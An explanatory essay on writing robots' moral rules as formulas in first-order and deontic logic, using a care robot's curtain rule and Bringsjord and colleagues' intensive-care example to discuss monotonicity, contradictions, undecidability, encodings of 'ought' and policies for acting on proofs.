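# Encoding moral rules for robots in monotonic first-order logic, and the limits of doing so

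## Background: deciding by proof from moral rules

One way to make a robot behave ethically is to write its moral rules as logical formulas and have it act only on what it can prove from them. For example, suppose a nursing home resident, Maria, asks a care robot to open the curtains in her room. The robot has a rule that it should open the curtains for any resident who asks. From this general rule and the particular fact that Maria has asked, it can prove that it should open hers. A computer can find and check this proof using only the form of the formulas, without understanding what they mean.

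The curtains are a stock example in research on SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules), which have the form "when A then B, unless C in which case D". The full rule, in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), has two more clauses. If the user is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why. If the user is highly distressed, it opens them after all. The opening clause is enough to show how the logic works, and leaving out the other two shows where the logic has problems.

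### The proof in full

First-order logic is the standard logic of objects, their properties and the relations between them. To use it, the robot's designers first fix a signature, the list of names and predicates in which they will write everything else. A predicate is an expression that is true or false of a thing. The curtain case needs one name, m for Maria, and two predicates:

- Asks(x): x asks the robot to open the curtains in x's room
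- ShouldOpen(x): the robot should open the curtains in x's room

Predicates can also take two places, as in Visits(x, y), to express a relation. Here the variable x ranges over the residents. The quantifier ∀x means "for every x", and ∃x means "there is at least one x". In the following proof, an arrow means "if … then".

1. ∀x (Asks(x) → ShouldOpen(x)) (premise: the rule)
2. Asks(m) (premise: the fact)
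3. Asks(m) → ShouldOpen(m) (from 1, putting m for x)
4. ShouldOpen(m) (from 2 and 3)

Lines 3 and 4 each apply an inference rule described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000). Universal elimination turns a statement about everything into the same statement about one named thing. Modus ponens takes "if A then B" together with A and yields B. A machine can apply both rules because they depend only on the form of the formulas.

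The robot needs the name in line 2 to prove whose curtains it should open. Suppose a microphone in the corridor picks up a request and the robot cannot tell whose voice it is. Its premise is then only ∃x Asks(x), "some resident asks". From that and the rule it can prove ∃x ShouldOpen(x), meaning that there is a resident whose curtains it should open. It cannot prove which resident, so the conclusion is of little use.

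### Entailment

A proof is a series of moves with symbols, while entailment concerns truth. A set of premises entails a sentence if the sentence is true in every situation where all the premises are true. Logicians define such a situation precisely as an interpretation, which consists of a set of objects, an object for each name to stand for, and, for each one-place predicate, the set of objects it is true of. An interpretation that makes all the sentences in a set true is a model of that set. If Γ (gamma) is the set of premises and φ (phi) is the sentence, then Γ ⊨ φ ("Γ entails φ") means that φ is true in every model of Γ.

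In the curtain case, in any interpretation where both premises are true, the rule means that everyone in the set of askers is also in the set of people whose curtains the robot should open. The fact means that Maria is in the set of askers. So she is also in the second set, whatever else the interpretation contains.

First-order logic is sound and complete. Soundness means that premises entail whatever the robot can prove from them, so no proof leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Completeness means that if the premises entail a sentence, a proof of it exists. Soundness attracts people to the method because it guarantees that the decision follows from the premises, but it doesn't guarantee that the premises are right.

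To show that a sentence does not follow from some premises, one describes a counter-model, a situation in which the premises are true and the sentence is false. The rule covers only residents who ask, so on its own it entails neither ShouldOpen(m) nor its negation, ¬ShouldOpen(m). ShouldOpen(m) could be false on an evening when nobody asks and the curtains can stay as they are, and true on a morning when Maria has not asked but her doctor has ordered daylight. The rule holds in both situations. So a robot that fails to prove that it should do something has not proved that it should not, and designers have to decide separately what it does when it can prove neither.

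### Monotonicity

Classical first-order logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Formally, if Γ ⊨ φ and Γ ⊆ Δ (every sentence in Γ is also in Δ), then Δ ⊨ φ. Any model of Δ makes every sentence in Δ true, including those in Γ, so it is also a model of Γ. Since φ is true in every model of Γ, it is true in every model of Δ.

This is partly an advantage for engineers, because a robot's rule base, the finite set of formulas that holds its ethical rules and general knowledge, may be very large. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, estimate that a hospital robot would probably have at most about four million formulas, including those that describe its surroundings. Once the robot has proved from two of them that it should open the curtains, it doesn't need to check the rest,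 because no other formula can undo the proof.

The trouble is that sometimes something should. Let the robot notice that Maria is undressed, and add a third premise, Undressed(m). Lines 1 to 4 go through exactly as before, and the robot still concludes that it should open the curtains. It could add that the window faces a busy street, or that Maria would be mortified, and the conclusion would stand. People do not reason like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* gives the presumption of innocence as a clear case: a court infers from the mere fact that someone is standing trial that the person is innocent, and takes the inference back when the evidence comes in. (Logics that permit such withdrawals, called nonmonotonic, date from the late 1970s.)

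Monotonicity applies only when premises are added. If the designers replace line 1 with a rule that covers only residents who are dressed, the old conclusion no longer follows, because it depended on the original rule. If Maria changes her mind, the robot can delete line 2. But as long as it keeps both lines, the conclusion follows no matter what else it learns.

### Contradictions and endless searches

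In classical logic, any sentence follows from a contradiction, a property called the principle of explosion. If the robot can prove both ShouldOpen(m) and ¬ShouldOpen(m), it can also prove that it should lock Maria in her room. Premises entail a sentence when no interpretation makes the premises true and the sentence false. No interpretation makes both ShouldOpen(m) and ¬ShouldOpen(m) true, so together they entail every sentence, including the one about locking her in. To prove that sentence, the robot can assume that it should not lock her in, derive the contradiction from its premises, and reject the assumption.

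This depends partly on monotonicity, since the extra assumption leaves the contradiction in place. An inconsistent set of premises proves every sentence of the language, so a robot that acts on whatever it can prove no longer has any constraint on its behaviour. Classical logic keeps this principle, but some logicians object that the conclusion need have nothing to do with the premises, and they have built "paraconsistent" logics without it.

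Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether a first-order sentence is valid (true in every interpretation), or whether a finite set of premises entails it. Both questions are semi-decidable. Every proof is finite, so a program that works through all possible proofs in order will eventually find one if one exists, but may search forever if none does. For example, if a robot's rules don't require it to open the curtains, a prover looking for a proof that they do may never stop.

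In practice, a prover stops when it finds a proof, when it detects that there is none, or when it "simply runs out of resources", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning*. How much this matters depends on the rules. If they use only one-place predicates, as in the curtain proof, a program can always determine whether a proof exists. The general result becomes relevant once the designers add relations such as Visits(x, y), which are hard to avoid when describing a nursing home.

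### Where the idea came from

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wanted something like this in the seventeenth century. He planned a universal notation, and *The Logic of Leibniz* (Couturat, 2012) describes its main advantage as letting people reason by calculating, as in arithmetic and algebra. In a 1685 passage, which the MacTutor history of mathematics archive reproduces, Leibniz imagined people in a dispute simply saying "Let us calculate" and seeing who was right.

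Isaac Asimov supplied the best-known set of rules in his 1942 story "Runaround". A robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; it must obey human orders, except where they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence, as long as this does not conflict with the first two laws. The second and third laws therefore contain exceptions. Translating even the first law from English into a formula takes more logical machinery than the curtain rule.

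Machines began proving theorems in 1956, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's program Logic Theorist proved that if p implies q, then not-q implies not-p. Logic-based AI extended this approach from theorems to action by storing a machine's knowledge as logical sentences and using inference to determine what it should do. Machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that behave morally, took shape as a research field with workshops in 2004 and 2005.

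Bringsjord and colleagues then stated the method most plainly. They proposed that robots should perform only actions that they can prove permissible in a deontic logic (a logic with operators for obligation, permission and prohibition) selected by humans. Deontic logic goes beyond first-order logic, but they recommended encoding it in first-order logic so that ordinary theorem provers could find the proofs.

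They chose logic for several reasons. Ethicists already state their theories as sentences and argue from them, and logic has an excellent record in computer science. The strongest argument is about trust. Software that has passed every test can still fail the next one, whereas a proof that it will behave correctly rules this out. That seems right, but the proof still starts from premises that somebody had to choose. The appeal to ethicists is weaker, since not all of them think morality consists of rules. Particularists hold that moral rules are only rules of thumb, too crude for many real situations, so they would object to encoding morality as rules in the first place.

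Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, collected 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines and sorted them by technique. Logical reasoning was the most common. They also found probabilistic reasoning, machine learning, optimisation (scoring each possible action by a formula and taking the best) and case-based reasoning (applying the verdict from similar past cases). Only about a tenth of the papers relied on learning alone.

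"Logical reasoning", however, covers deontic logics, nonmonotonic logics and various rule-based systems. Only three papers used deductive logic by itself, and one more combined it with optimisation. Few people, then, build exactly the plain classical method, though many build something close to it.

Rules like the curtain rule are still in use. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a prototype on ARI, a humanoid robot, which guides a user through an exercise and asks whether to rest, stop or continue when the rule calls for it. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) derives rules by examining each of an agent's capabilities against moral and legal principles. It also uses those principles to review the capabilities themselves. For example, if a care robot can recognise that a patient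 is unwell, the duty of care means that it should also be able to call for help. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) uses the curtain rule itself as the example for a healthcare robot.

### Three different complaints

Critics of the method tend to group several objections together. For example, Tolmeijer and colleagues write in a single paragraph that every exception makes a rule longer, that rules can conflict, and that designers must settle all the relevant rules beforehand. Asking what caused one bad outcome helps separate these objections. Suppose the robot opens the curtains while Maria is undressed.

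The robot may have registered that she was undressed, but this made no difference because its conclusion still followed from the plain rule. Of the three complaints, only this one, that conclusions cannot be withdrawn, is about monotonicity. The designers can address it by writing the exception into the rule or by using a logic in which new facts can defeat old conclusions.

Or perhaps nobody had thought about undressed residents, so the signature had no predicate for being undressed and the robot could not represent the fact that mattered. Finite rules leave some cases uncovered in any logic, and a nonmonotonic system with the same vocabulary would have opened the curtains too. More foresight would have helped, or some provision for cases that the rules do not cover, such as calling a nurse.

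The rule may instead have been complete, including its exception, and the camera may have mistaken a bare shoulder for a beige cardigan. In that case the proof was valid, but one of its premises was false. Changing the logic or the rules cannot fix this, and a robot that used no logic would have the same problem if it relied on the same camera. The systems in the survey seldom faced the full problem. About a third took their input from real or simulated sensors, and roughly three in four needed a person to prepare the input by hand, at least in part.

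## Writing ethical rules as formulas

Someone has to choose a moral code before it can be written as formulas. Bringsjord and colleagues leave this choice to the people who oversee the robot and state no preference. The code might be utilitarian (judging acts by the welfare they produce), Kantian, or drawn from divine commands. A hospital could also mix theories, using utilitarian rules for painkiller doses and deontological rules, which forbid certain acts whatever their results, for mercy killing. Whatever the theory, the code has to classify particular medical procedures as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in a given context, and ethicists who know the setting would have to write those rules. Bringsjord and colleagues concede that the method is useless if people cannot formulate a code. They advise against building robots for life-or-death situations in which experts cannot state the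 governing principles in clear English.

The wish to formalise can influence which moral theory is chosen. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022), which encodes Kant's moral rule in the theorem prover Isabelle, justifies choosing Kant on the ground that his theory is amenable to formalisation. That is a fair reason for an early research project, but a care home that chose a theory this way would be letting ease of formalisation decide how its robot treats residents. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, avoid picking a single theory. They start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's seven basic duties (fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence, benevolence, self-improvement and justice) and add principles from law, professional codes and local culture. This covers more ground, but the principles can conflict, and somebody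 has to rank them for each setting.

### The signature and the three sets of formulas

Once they have an ethical code, the designers choose the signature, the set of non-logical symbols their formulas can use. For a hospital, Bringsjord and colleagues suggest predicates such as Medication, Surgical-Procedure and Patient, and the usual functions of arithmetic. A function forms new names from existing ones. For example, if m names Maria, the function "room" gives room(m), which names Maria's room.

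The formulas themselves fall into three sets:

- The ethical code, such as the curtain rule, or a rule against withholding pain medication in certain circumstances.
- General truths about the world, which have no ethical content. One of them is that "later than" is transitive: ∀x∀y∀z ((LaterThan(x, y) ∧ LaterThan(y, z)) → LaterThan(x, z)), where ∧ means "and".
- Facts about the particular site, such as the floor plan of the hospital.

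The general truths that a rule depends on are easy to forget because people rarely state them. Suppose a rule forbids giving a second dose of a drug within four hours of the first. To apply it, the robot must be told how times are ordered, how to calculate the hours between them, and that a dose given by the night nurse also counts.

The robot reasons from all three sets together. The division mainly helps the people who maintain them, because a care home that moves to a new building can replace the floor plan without consulting an ethicist. A theorem prover treats every formula alike. If the floor plan puts Maria in the wrong room, the robot can derive a duty to open someone else's curtains, and the proof will look like one that starts from a faulty moral rule.

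### Why a duty needs its own notation

The simplest version of the curtain rule is ∀x (Asks(x) → Opens(x)), with no "should" in it. This describes a robot that always opens the curtains for residents who ask. If the robot fails once, the formula is false, and a robot that recorded its own failure would have contradictory premises. People break obligations and robots will too, so the formula for a duty has to remain true even when nobody fulfills it.

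For the same reason, a plan can be logically consistent with the rules and still break them. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024), on logics of what agents "see to", gives the example of Jade, who is obliged to drive on the left and is considering driving on the right. Her obligation and her plan together do not produce a contradiction. To catch the violation, a program has to check whether she is obliged to do the contrary of what she plans.

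### "Ought" as a predicate on actions

The predicate ShouldOpen(x) from the curtain proof solves this problem for one action. But because "should" is part of the predicate, the designers need a new predicate for every duty and cannot write general rules about duties. The usual remedy is to treat actions as objects. Let open(m) name the action of opening Maria's curtains. Then Ought(r, open(m)) means that the robot r ought to perform that action, and one formula can cover every agent and action: ∀x∀a (Ought(x, a) → Permitted(x, a)).

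Logicians call this move reification. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) describes a framework by Gordon and Hobbs that applies it very widely. Besides the sentence "John leaves", their logic has an object, John's leaving. One predicate is for whether it really takes place, and others are for modalities. *Norm Based Causal Reasoning in Textual Corpus* adds time with the formula Must(P, A, t), which means that at moment t, agent A has to bring about property P. In *Compliance checking in reified IO logic via SHACL* (2021), obligations, permissions and definitions are three separate sets of if-then rules, so a rule expresses an obligation by belonging to the set of obligations.

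Any first-order prover can use a predicate immediately, but Ought applies to the name of an action, and names have no logical structure that the prover can use. Suppose the robot ought to open the curtains and turn off the lamp. The designers have to name the joint action and add an axiom to derive a duty to do each part. For "ought not" they might introduce refrain(open(m)), but this is just another name, and the prover cannot connect it to leaving the curtains shut until somebody adds an axiom linking the two.

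### "Ought" as a modal operator

A modal operator attaches to a whole sentence, as "not" does. In standard deontic logic, ○P means that it ought to be the case that P. The other moral notions follow by definition: P is forbidden if ○¬P, and permissible if ¬○¬P. To ordinary propositional logic, including modus ponens, the system adds two axioms and a rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out:

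- ○(P → Q) → (○P → ○Q). If it ought to be that P implies Q, and P ought to be the case, then Q ought to be the case.
- ○P → ¬○¬P. If P ought to be the case, then it is not so that its opposite ought to be the case. This axiom excludes conflicting obligations.
- If P is a theorem, then ○P is a theorem.

The rule about theorems applies only to what the logic proves without any premises. It does not imply that whatever happens ought to happen. For example, the fact that Maria is lying on the floor does not imply that she ought to be.

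Logicians explain the operator through possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A world is acceptable if people meet every obligation in it, and ○P is true if P holds in every acceptable world. The axiom against conflicts amounts to assuming that at least one acceptable world exists. If ○P and ○¬P were both true, P would have to be both true and false in that world.

Because the operator applies to sentences, the robot can reason about their logical parts without extra axioms. For example, it can derive ○P and ○Q from ○(P ∧ Q). Some derived duties are unwelcome, however. P implies "P or Q", so ○P implies ○(P ∨ Q), where ∨ means "or". If the robot ought to give Maria her tablet, then it ought to give her the tablet or throw it away. This "or" statement is true in every acceptable world because she gets the tablet in all of them. But a robot that considered only this derived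 duty could satisfy it by throwing the tablet away, leaving Maria without her medicine.

The axiom against conflicts causes a more serious problem when the rules produce conflicting duties, such as a duty to open the curtains because Maria asked and a duty to keep them shut for her privacy. With the operator, this is a contradiction, from which the robot can prove anything. With the predicate Ought, the two duties are consistent unless the designers add an axiom that forbids such conflicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls all three principles listed above contestable, and a survey chapter also titled *Deontic Logic* calls the name "standard deontic logic" a misnomer because the system is no longer the standard.

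Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, compare two ways to write a conditional rule, P → ○Q and ○(P → Q), and prefer the first, which keeps the operator in the conclusion. In the curtain case, Asks(m) → ○Open(r, m) means that Maria's request creates a duty. With ○(Asks(m) → Open(r, m)), her request creates none, because there may be no acceptable world in which she asks, and the conditional is then true in all of them even with the curtains shut. *Automated Kantian Ethics* instead uses a two-place operator, O{A|B}, which means "A is obligatory in context B".

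Standard deontic logic also leaves out who has the duty. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore use a logic based on work by John Horty, which has operators for agents. Δₓ P means that x sees to it that P, and ⊖ₓ P means that x ought to see to it that P. They stress that ⊖ₓ P differs from "it ought to be that x sees to it that P". For example, it might be good if the robot read to Maria every evening, even if the robot had no duty to. The distinction may matter little in simple cases. In *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015) rewrote the intensive-care example from the 2006 paper with the standard deontic operator and reached the same conclusion.

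First-order logic has no operator like ○, but its quantifiers can express the same thing if worlds are treated as objects. Each predicate gets an extra place for a world, and ○Open(r, m) at world w becomes ∀v (Acceptable(w, v) → Open(r, m, v)). The axiom against conflicts becomes ∀w∃v Acceptable(w, v). Furbach and colleagues translate deontic formulas in a similar way into a restricted part of first-order logic, where their prover can always determine whether a set of rules is consistent. However, the original rules cannot contain quantifiers over people and things, so a nursing home would need a separate curtain rule for each resident.

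### "Ought" as a function

Bringsjord and colleagues suggest another encoding for readers who want to check their example with an ordinary first-order prover. It turns nearly everything into a name, including "ought" and "not". In T(o(r1, n(term))), "term" names the ending of a patient's life support. The function n takes the name of a statement and yields the name of its negation. The function o takes r1 and that name, and yields the name of the statement that robot R1 ought to see to it that the negation is true. T, the only predicate, means that the named statement is a theorem. The formula therefore means that, provably, R1 ought to see to it that life support does not end.

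Since o(r1, n(term)) is itself a name, it can go inside another o to express an obligation about obligations, which the intensive-care example needs. The predicate Ought cannot be nested this way, because Ought(r, open(m)) is a sentence and the second argument of Ought must be a name. Variables can also range over statements, so one formula can express the axiom against conflicts: ∀x∀p (T(o(x, p)) → T(n(o(x, n(p))))).

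The drawback is that the prover's built-in treatment of "not" and "if" no longer applies inside T. Every principle of the logic needs its own axiom, even modus ponens: ∀p∀q ((T(if(p, q)) ∧ T(p)) → T(q)). In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) judge that encoding a whole proof system in this way is accurate but can be inefficient. They find that simply writing modal operators as predicates is fastest but soon leads to contradictions.

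*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) shows how such a contradiction arises. Moe is the owner of a knife. A detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, but she does not know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" is a first-order predicate, a prover can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" wherever it occurs, because both name the same man. It can then prove that the detective knows that Moe is the killer, which contradicts the true premise that she does not. Turning "knows" into a function would not help unless the designers also encoded the names.

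The substitution causes no problems for plain duties. If the robot ought to open Maria's curtains and Maria is the oldest resident, then it ought to open the oldest resident's curtains. But many moral principles refer to what somebody knows or intends. For example, the doctrine of double effect permits some harmful acts only if the agent does not intend the harm.

Govindarajulu and colleagues propose a compromise called shadowing. Their program replaces each modal statement with an opaque symbol before calling a first-order prover, so the prover cannot substitute anything inside the statement. If the prover finds no proof, the program applies separate rules for belief and obligation, adds the results to the premises and calls the prover again. This keeps most of the first-order prover's speed, but as of 2019 they had not yet proved the procedure sound and complete.

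### Asimov's first law

Bringsjord and colleagues offer this as the sort of formula that Asimov's first law requires:

∀x∀y∀p ((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → ⊖ₓ¬p))

If x is a robot, y is a human and p is a state of affairs injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that p does not come about. This rule covers harm through inaction, because a robot may have to intervene to prevent p. It also gives every robot a duty to prevent every injury to every human, even injuries it cannot prevent. The rule does not define "injurious". A surgeon's incision is an injury in one sense, so whoever writes the axioms for Injurious will make many of the ethical decisions.

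The variable p causes the logical problem. In first-order logic, variables range over objects and can appear only where a name could. Injurious(p, y) follows this rule, but ¬p breaks it because "not" must apply to a sentence rather than a name.

One solution is to let variables stand for sentences. A state of affairs corresponds to the set of possible worlds where it holds, so "for every p" means "for every set of worlds", as in the logic that *Product closure of some second-order modal logics* (2010) defines. Quantifying over sets requires second-order logic. *Why Does Propositional Quantification Make Modal and Temporal Logics on Trees Robustly* (2021) recounts Kit Fine's 1970 result that the basic modal logic K, on which standard deontic logic builds, becomes undecidable when such quantifiers are added. Fine proved this by reduction from second-order arithmetic, which has no complete proof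 system. So the robot's searches would not be guaranteed to end, and some conclusions would follow from its rules but have no proof for it to find.

The alternative is to stay in first-order logic and treat states of affairs as objects, using the function encoding:

∀x∀y∀p ((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y) ∧ Injurious(p, y)) → T(o(x, n(p))))

This is an ordinary first-order formula. The event calculus, a first-order system for reasoning about change over time, similarly uses terms called "fluents" to represent states of the world, and *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018) adopts them. But the robot can derive specific duties only about states of affairs that its signature can name, and the designers must also write axioms connecting each name with the facts. If they provide names for falls and burns but none for loneliness, the law will never require the robot to do anything about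 loneliness.

The calculus in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* has the same limit. It treats actions and moments as objects, so it can express that an agent complies with the doctrine in every action and at every moment. But it describes situations by formulas and has no quantifiers over formulas, so it cannot express that the agent complies in every situation.

### Getting the rules from people

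Notation does not help people decide which rules to write. Townsend and colleagues have a group of users, carers, lawyers, ethicists, engineers, community leaders and members of the public work out the rules. They illustrate the method with a robot being developed to help people dress at home, and the curtain rule comes from this example.

The group first lists the principles that matter in the setting, including autonomy, privacy and the avoidance of harm. A robot cannot act on these principles directly, so the group looks for concrete proxies to represent them. For autonomy, it finds the user's assent and the user's instructions. Engineers explain what the robot can do, and the group matches the proxies to those abilities. This robot can recognise speech and control the curtains, so a preliminary rule is that it should open them when the user tells it to.

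Next the group asks how obeying the rule could damage any of the principles. The exception for someone undressed comes from ranking privacy above obedience. The group then examines the longer rule in the same way, and adds the exception for distress because a refusal could itself do harm. It repeats this process until it finds no new concerns. Some of the exceptions are mundane. For example, another rule has the robot close the curtains before dressing someone, unless they are on the third floor or higher.

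The method makes the reasons for each clause visible, which a bare formula does not. It also ties the robot's ethics to its hardware, since a robot that cannot detect distress cannot follow a rule about it. Townsend and colleagues accept that the group may fail to agree, and that rules about privacy do not capture everything that respect for privacy involves. They work through a single robot and do not test whether a different group would arrive at the same rules. (Some other projects have a program learn its rules from cases that ethicists have judged.)

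### How autonomy becomes assent

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* makes this kind of elicitation the second of five stages. Developers specify what the robot can do, elicit the rules, check them for conflicts and other defects, build the robot, and verify that it complies. They may go back to an earlier stage, and if they cannot complete one, they cancel the robot. Cancellation counts as a good outcome in this process, because it keeps a machine that would violate people's norms out of use.

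The example is a mobile robot with an arm. It helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook pasta, and calls for help in an emergency. Its vocabulary contains events, such as HumanOnFloor, and measures, which are values the robot can read when needed. The rule writers choose assent as the proxy for respecting autonomy and map it to a measure called humanAssents, which is either true or false. In the resulting rule, when a person is on the floor, the robot calls emergency support within four minutes unless humanAssents is false, in which case it must not call during that time.

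Townsend and colleagues describe autonomy as a person's effective capacity to make her own decisions about things of practical importance in her life. Reducing autonomy to a single value, humanAssents, loses much of this meaning. The most dangerous loss is the difference between refusing and not answering. Someone who has fallen and lost consciousness cannot assent, so humanAssents is false and the rule forbids the robot to call for help. A formal check of the rules can reveal this problem before anyone gets hurt. In the repaired rule, the ban applies only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot then needs a new ability to ask whether the person is okay and detect whether she responds.

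The measure also leaves out how long consent lasts. A person's consent may need renewing only after days or weeks, while the robot's sensors and control program cycle in a fraction of a second. The designers have to decide how long a "yes" remains valid, how often to ask again, and whose "yes" to trust. A user with a cognitive impairment may agree to something she does not understand, and humanAssents would still be true.

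A robot can prove that it followed the answer it recorded from a person, but the person may have decided differently with a clear head. Doctors who rely on signed consent forms face much the same problem.

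## Deriving a decision from the rules

To show how robots would derive a decision from a code, Bringsjord and colleagues imagine two robots on the night shift in an intensive-care ward. R1 looks after a patient on life support, who should gradually come off it as her strength returns. R2 looks after a patient in extreme pain who needs a very expensive painkiller. Each robot could do one serious wrong. R1 could end its patient's life support without authorisation to give her organs to five people on waiting lists. R2 could delay its patient's painkiller to save the hospital money. The formulas call these actions "term" and "delay".

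The hospital has four codes to choose from. Here ⊖₁ marks a duty of R1 and ⊖₂ a duty of R2.

- J, a harsh utilitarian code: ⊖₁ term
- J*: everything in J, and ⊖₂ delay
- O, which is closer to common sense: ⊖₂ ¬delay
- O*: everything in O, and ⊖₁ ¬term

The English paraphrase of J* assigns the duty to delay the painkiller to R1, but the formula assigns it to R2. A theorem prover uses only the formula, so it cannot detect this kind of error.

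Bringsjord and colleagues then label the four possible outcomes by hand:

| R1's patient | R2's patient | Label |
|---|---|---|
| stays on life support | gets the painkiller on time | +!! (best) |
| stays on life support | gets it late | − (bad) |
| loses life support | gets the painkiller on time | −! (worse) |
| loses life support | gets it late | −!! (worst) |

Each row is a conditional in the rule base. The first row is (Δ₁ ¬term ∧ Δ₂ ¬delay) → (+!!), where Δ₁ means "R1 sees to it that".

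There is a gap between the codes, which state what the robots ought to do, and the table, which depends on what they actually do. To close it, Bringsjord and colleagues assume that the robots always meet their "stringent" obligations: ⊖ₓ(⊖ₓ P) → Δₓ P. If x ought to see to it that x ought to see to P, then x does see to P. The codes themselves contain only ordinary duties, so people have to help establish that these duties are stringent, using an interactive reasoning program. After that the proof for O* is short:

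1. O* (supposed)
2. O and ⊖₁ ¬term (from 1 and the definition of O*)
3. ⊖₂ ¬delay (from O)
4. Δ₁ ¬term and Δ₂ ¬delay (from 2 and 3, with both duties stringent)
5. +!! (from 4 and the first row of the table)

The overseers check whether each code proves +!!. J, J* and O do not. J and J* fail because they have R1 end the life support. O fails because it contains no duty for R1. O therefore allows a situation in which R2 gives the painkiller on time while R1 switches off the life support.

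The hospital can therefore use the prover to find which code secures the outcome it wants, but it must choose that outcome itself. In the proof, +!! is only a symbol. If someone who cared most about the five people on the waiting lists and the hospital's budget had attached it to the bottom row, the prover would have selected J*, and the proof would have been equally valid. The answer is also unsurprising in such a small example, because O* requires exactly the two things that the best row describes. The method would be more useful for a code with hundreds of rules, whose combined effects nobody could see by reading them.

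Furbach and colleagues ran their version of the example, with the standard deontic operator, on the theorem prover Hyper. They gave Hyper the rules, the code O* and the formula ¬○(+!!), which means that the best outcome is not obligatory and is the denial of what they hoped to prove. Hyper showed that these could not all be true together, so the rules and O* entail ○(+!!). The other three codes did not pass this test. Hyper took 0.048 seconds excluding the translation of the formulas into its input format, and about 2.6 seconds including it. Pellet, another reasoning program, took about 2.5 seconds.

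This version doesn't assume that the robots meet their duties, so it proves only that the best outcome holds in every acceptable world. Whether the ward is in one of those worlds depends on what R1 and R2 do.

### Two policies for acting on proofs

Under Bringsjord and colleagues' rule, here called the permission policy, a robot may do only what it can prove permissible. They add that it must perform all its obligatory actions, except in cases of ties and conflicts. The obvious alternative is a prohibition policy, under which a robot may do anything it cannot prove forbidden.

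Logicians have a similar distinction for permission itself. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, describes strong permission, which covers only what the rules explicitly permit, and weak permission, which covers whatever they do not explicitly prohibit. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) reports that researchers had largely neglected how to compute either kind, and works out a method in a logic where new information can withdraw conclusions. The two policies can also be compared in ordinary first-order logic, and two rules about the curtains are enough to do it:

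1. ∀x (Asks(x) → Permitted(r, open(x)))
2. ∀x (Undressed(x) → Forbidden(r, open(x)))

| What the robot knows about Maria | Permission policy | Prohibition policy |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | may not open | may open |
| she has asked | may open | may open |
| she has asked and is undressed | may open | may not open |

In the last row, the robot under the prohibition policy changes its behaviour when it learns that Maria is undressed. Its logic is still monotonic, since it can prove everything it could prove before, as well as Forbidden(r, open(m)). But its earlier decision depended on being unable to prove that formula, and the new premise lets it do so. The robot under the permission policy still opens the curtains, because its decision depended on a proof that remains valid.

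The general pattern is easy to state. Write Γ ⊢ φ for "φ is provable from Γ", and let

- P(Γ) = the actions a such that Γ ⊢ Permitted(r, a)
- N(Γ) = the actions a such that Γ ⊬ Forbidden(r, a)

If Γ ⊆ Δ, then P(Γ) ⊆ P(Δ), but N(Δ) ⊆ N(Γ). As the robot learns more, its options under the permission policy can only grow, and its options under the prohibition policy can only shrink.

The prohibition policy can therefore handle only one layer of exceptions. In the full curtain rule, the robot should open the curtains after all if Maria is highly distressed. But once it has proved that opening them is forbidden, no fact about her distress can remove that proof, so the robot keeps them shut.

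Adding an axiom that nothing is both forbidden and permitted would not fix the permission policy. The axiom makes the premises in the last row of the table contradictory, and every statement follows from a contradiction. The robot could then do anything under the permission policy and nothing under the prohibition policy. Doing nothing is usually safer, but not if Maria has just fallen and needs help.

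The policies also differ when the rules have gaps. If no rule covers lifting residents, the prohibition policy allows the robot to lift Maria with any grip, while the permission policy forbids it to lift her even to get her out of a burning room. The permission policy also makes more work for the designers, because they have to write rules that grant permissions. In standard deontic logic every duty implies permission to do what it requires, but a code made up entirely of prohibitions would permit the robot only to refrain from things. Under the prohibition policy, a robot whose code contains no positive duties can comply by doing nothing. Stenseke notes that this may be the best way for a machine to obey "do not harm others".

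Designers can also combine the policies, so that the robot acts only if it can prove that the action is permitted and cannot prove that it is forbidden. With the two curtain rules, the robot would open the curtains when Maria asks and leave them shut when she is undressed, but it still couldn't respond to her distress.

### When the robot finds no proof

A theorem prover may stop without finding a proof even when one exists. Bringsjord and colleagues count a formula as unprovable only once they have found a counter-model, so they recommend using a theorem prover together with a model finder, a program that searches for counter-models.

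If the automated tools give no verdict, the robot suspends its behaviour while a team of human overseers works out whether the action is permissible, forbidden or obligatory. The overseers can send queries to the provers and use the answers in their own arguments. Bringsjord and colleagues want the proofs written in natural deduction so that the overseers can follow them. In this style, one makes an assumption, sees what follows and then discharges it, as mathematicians do. Many automated provers instead use resolution, which produces proofs that hardly anyone can read.

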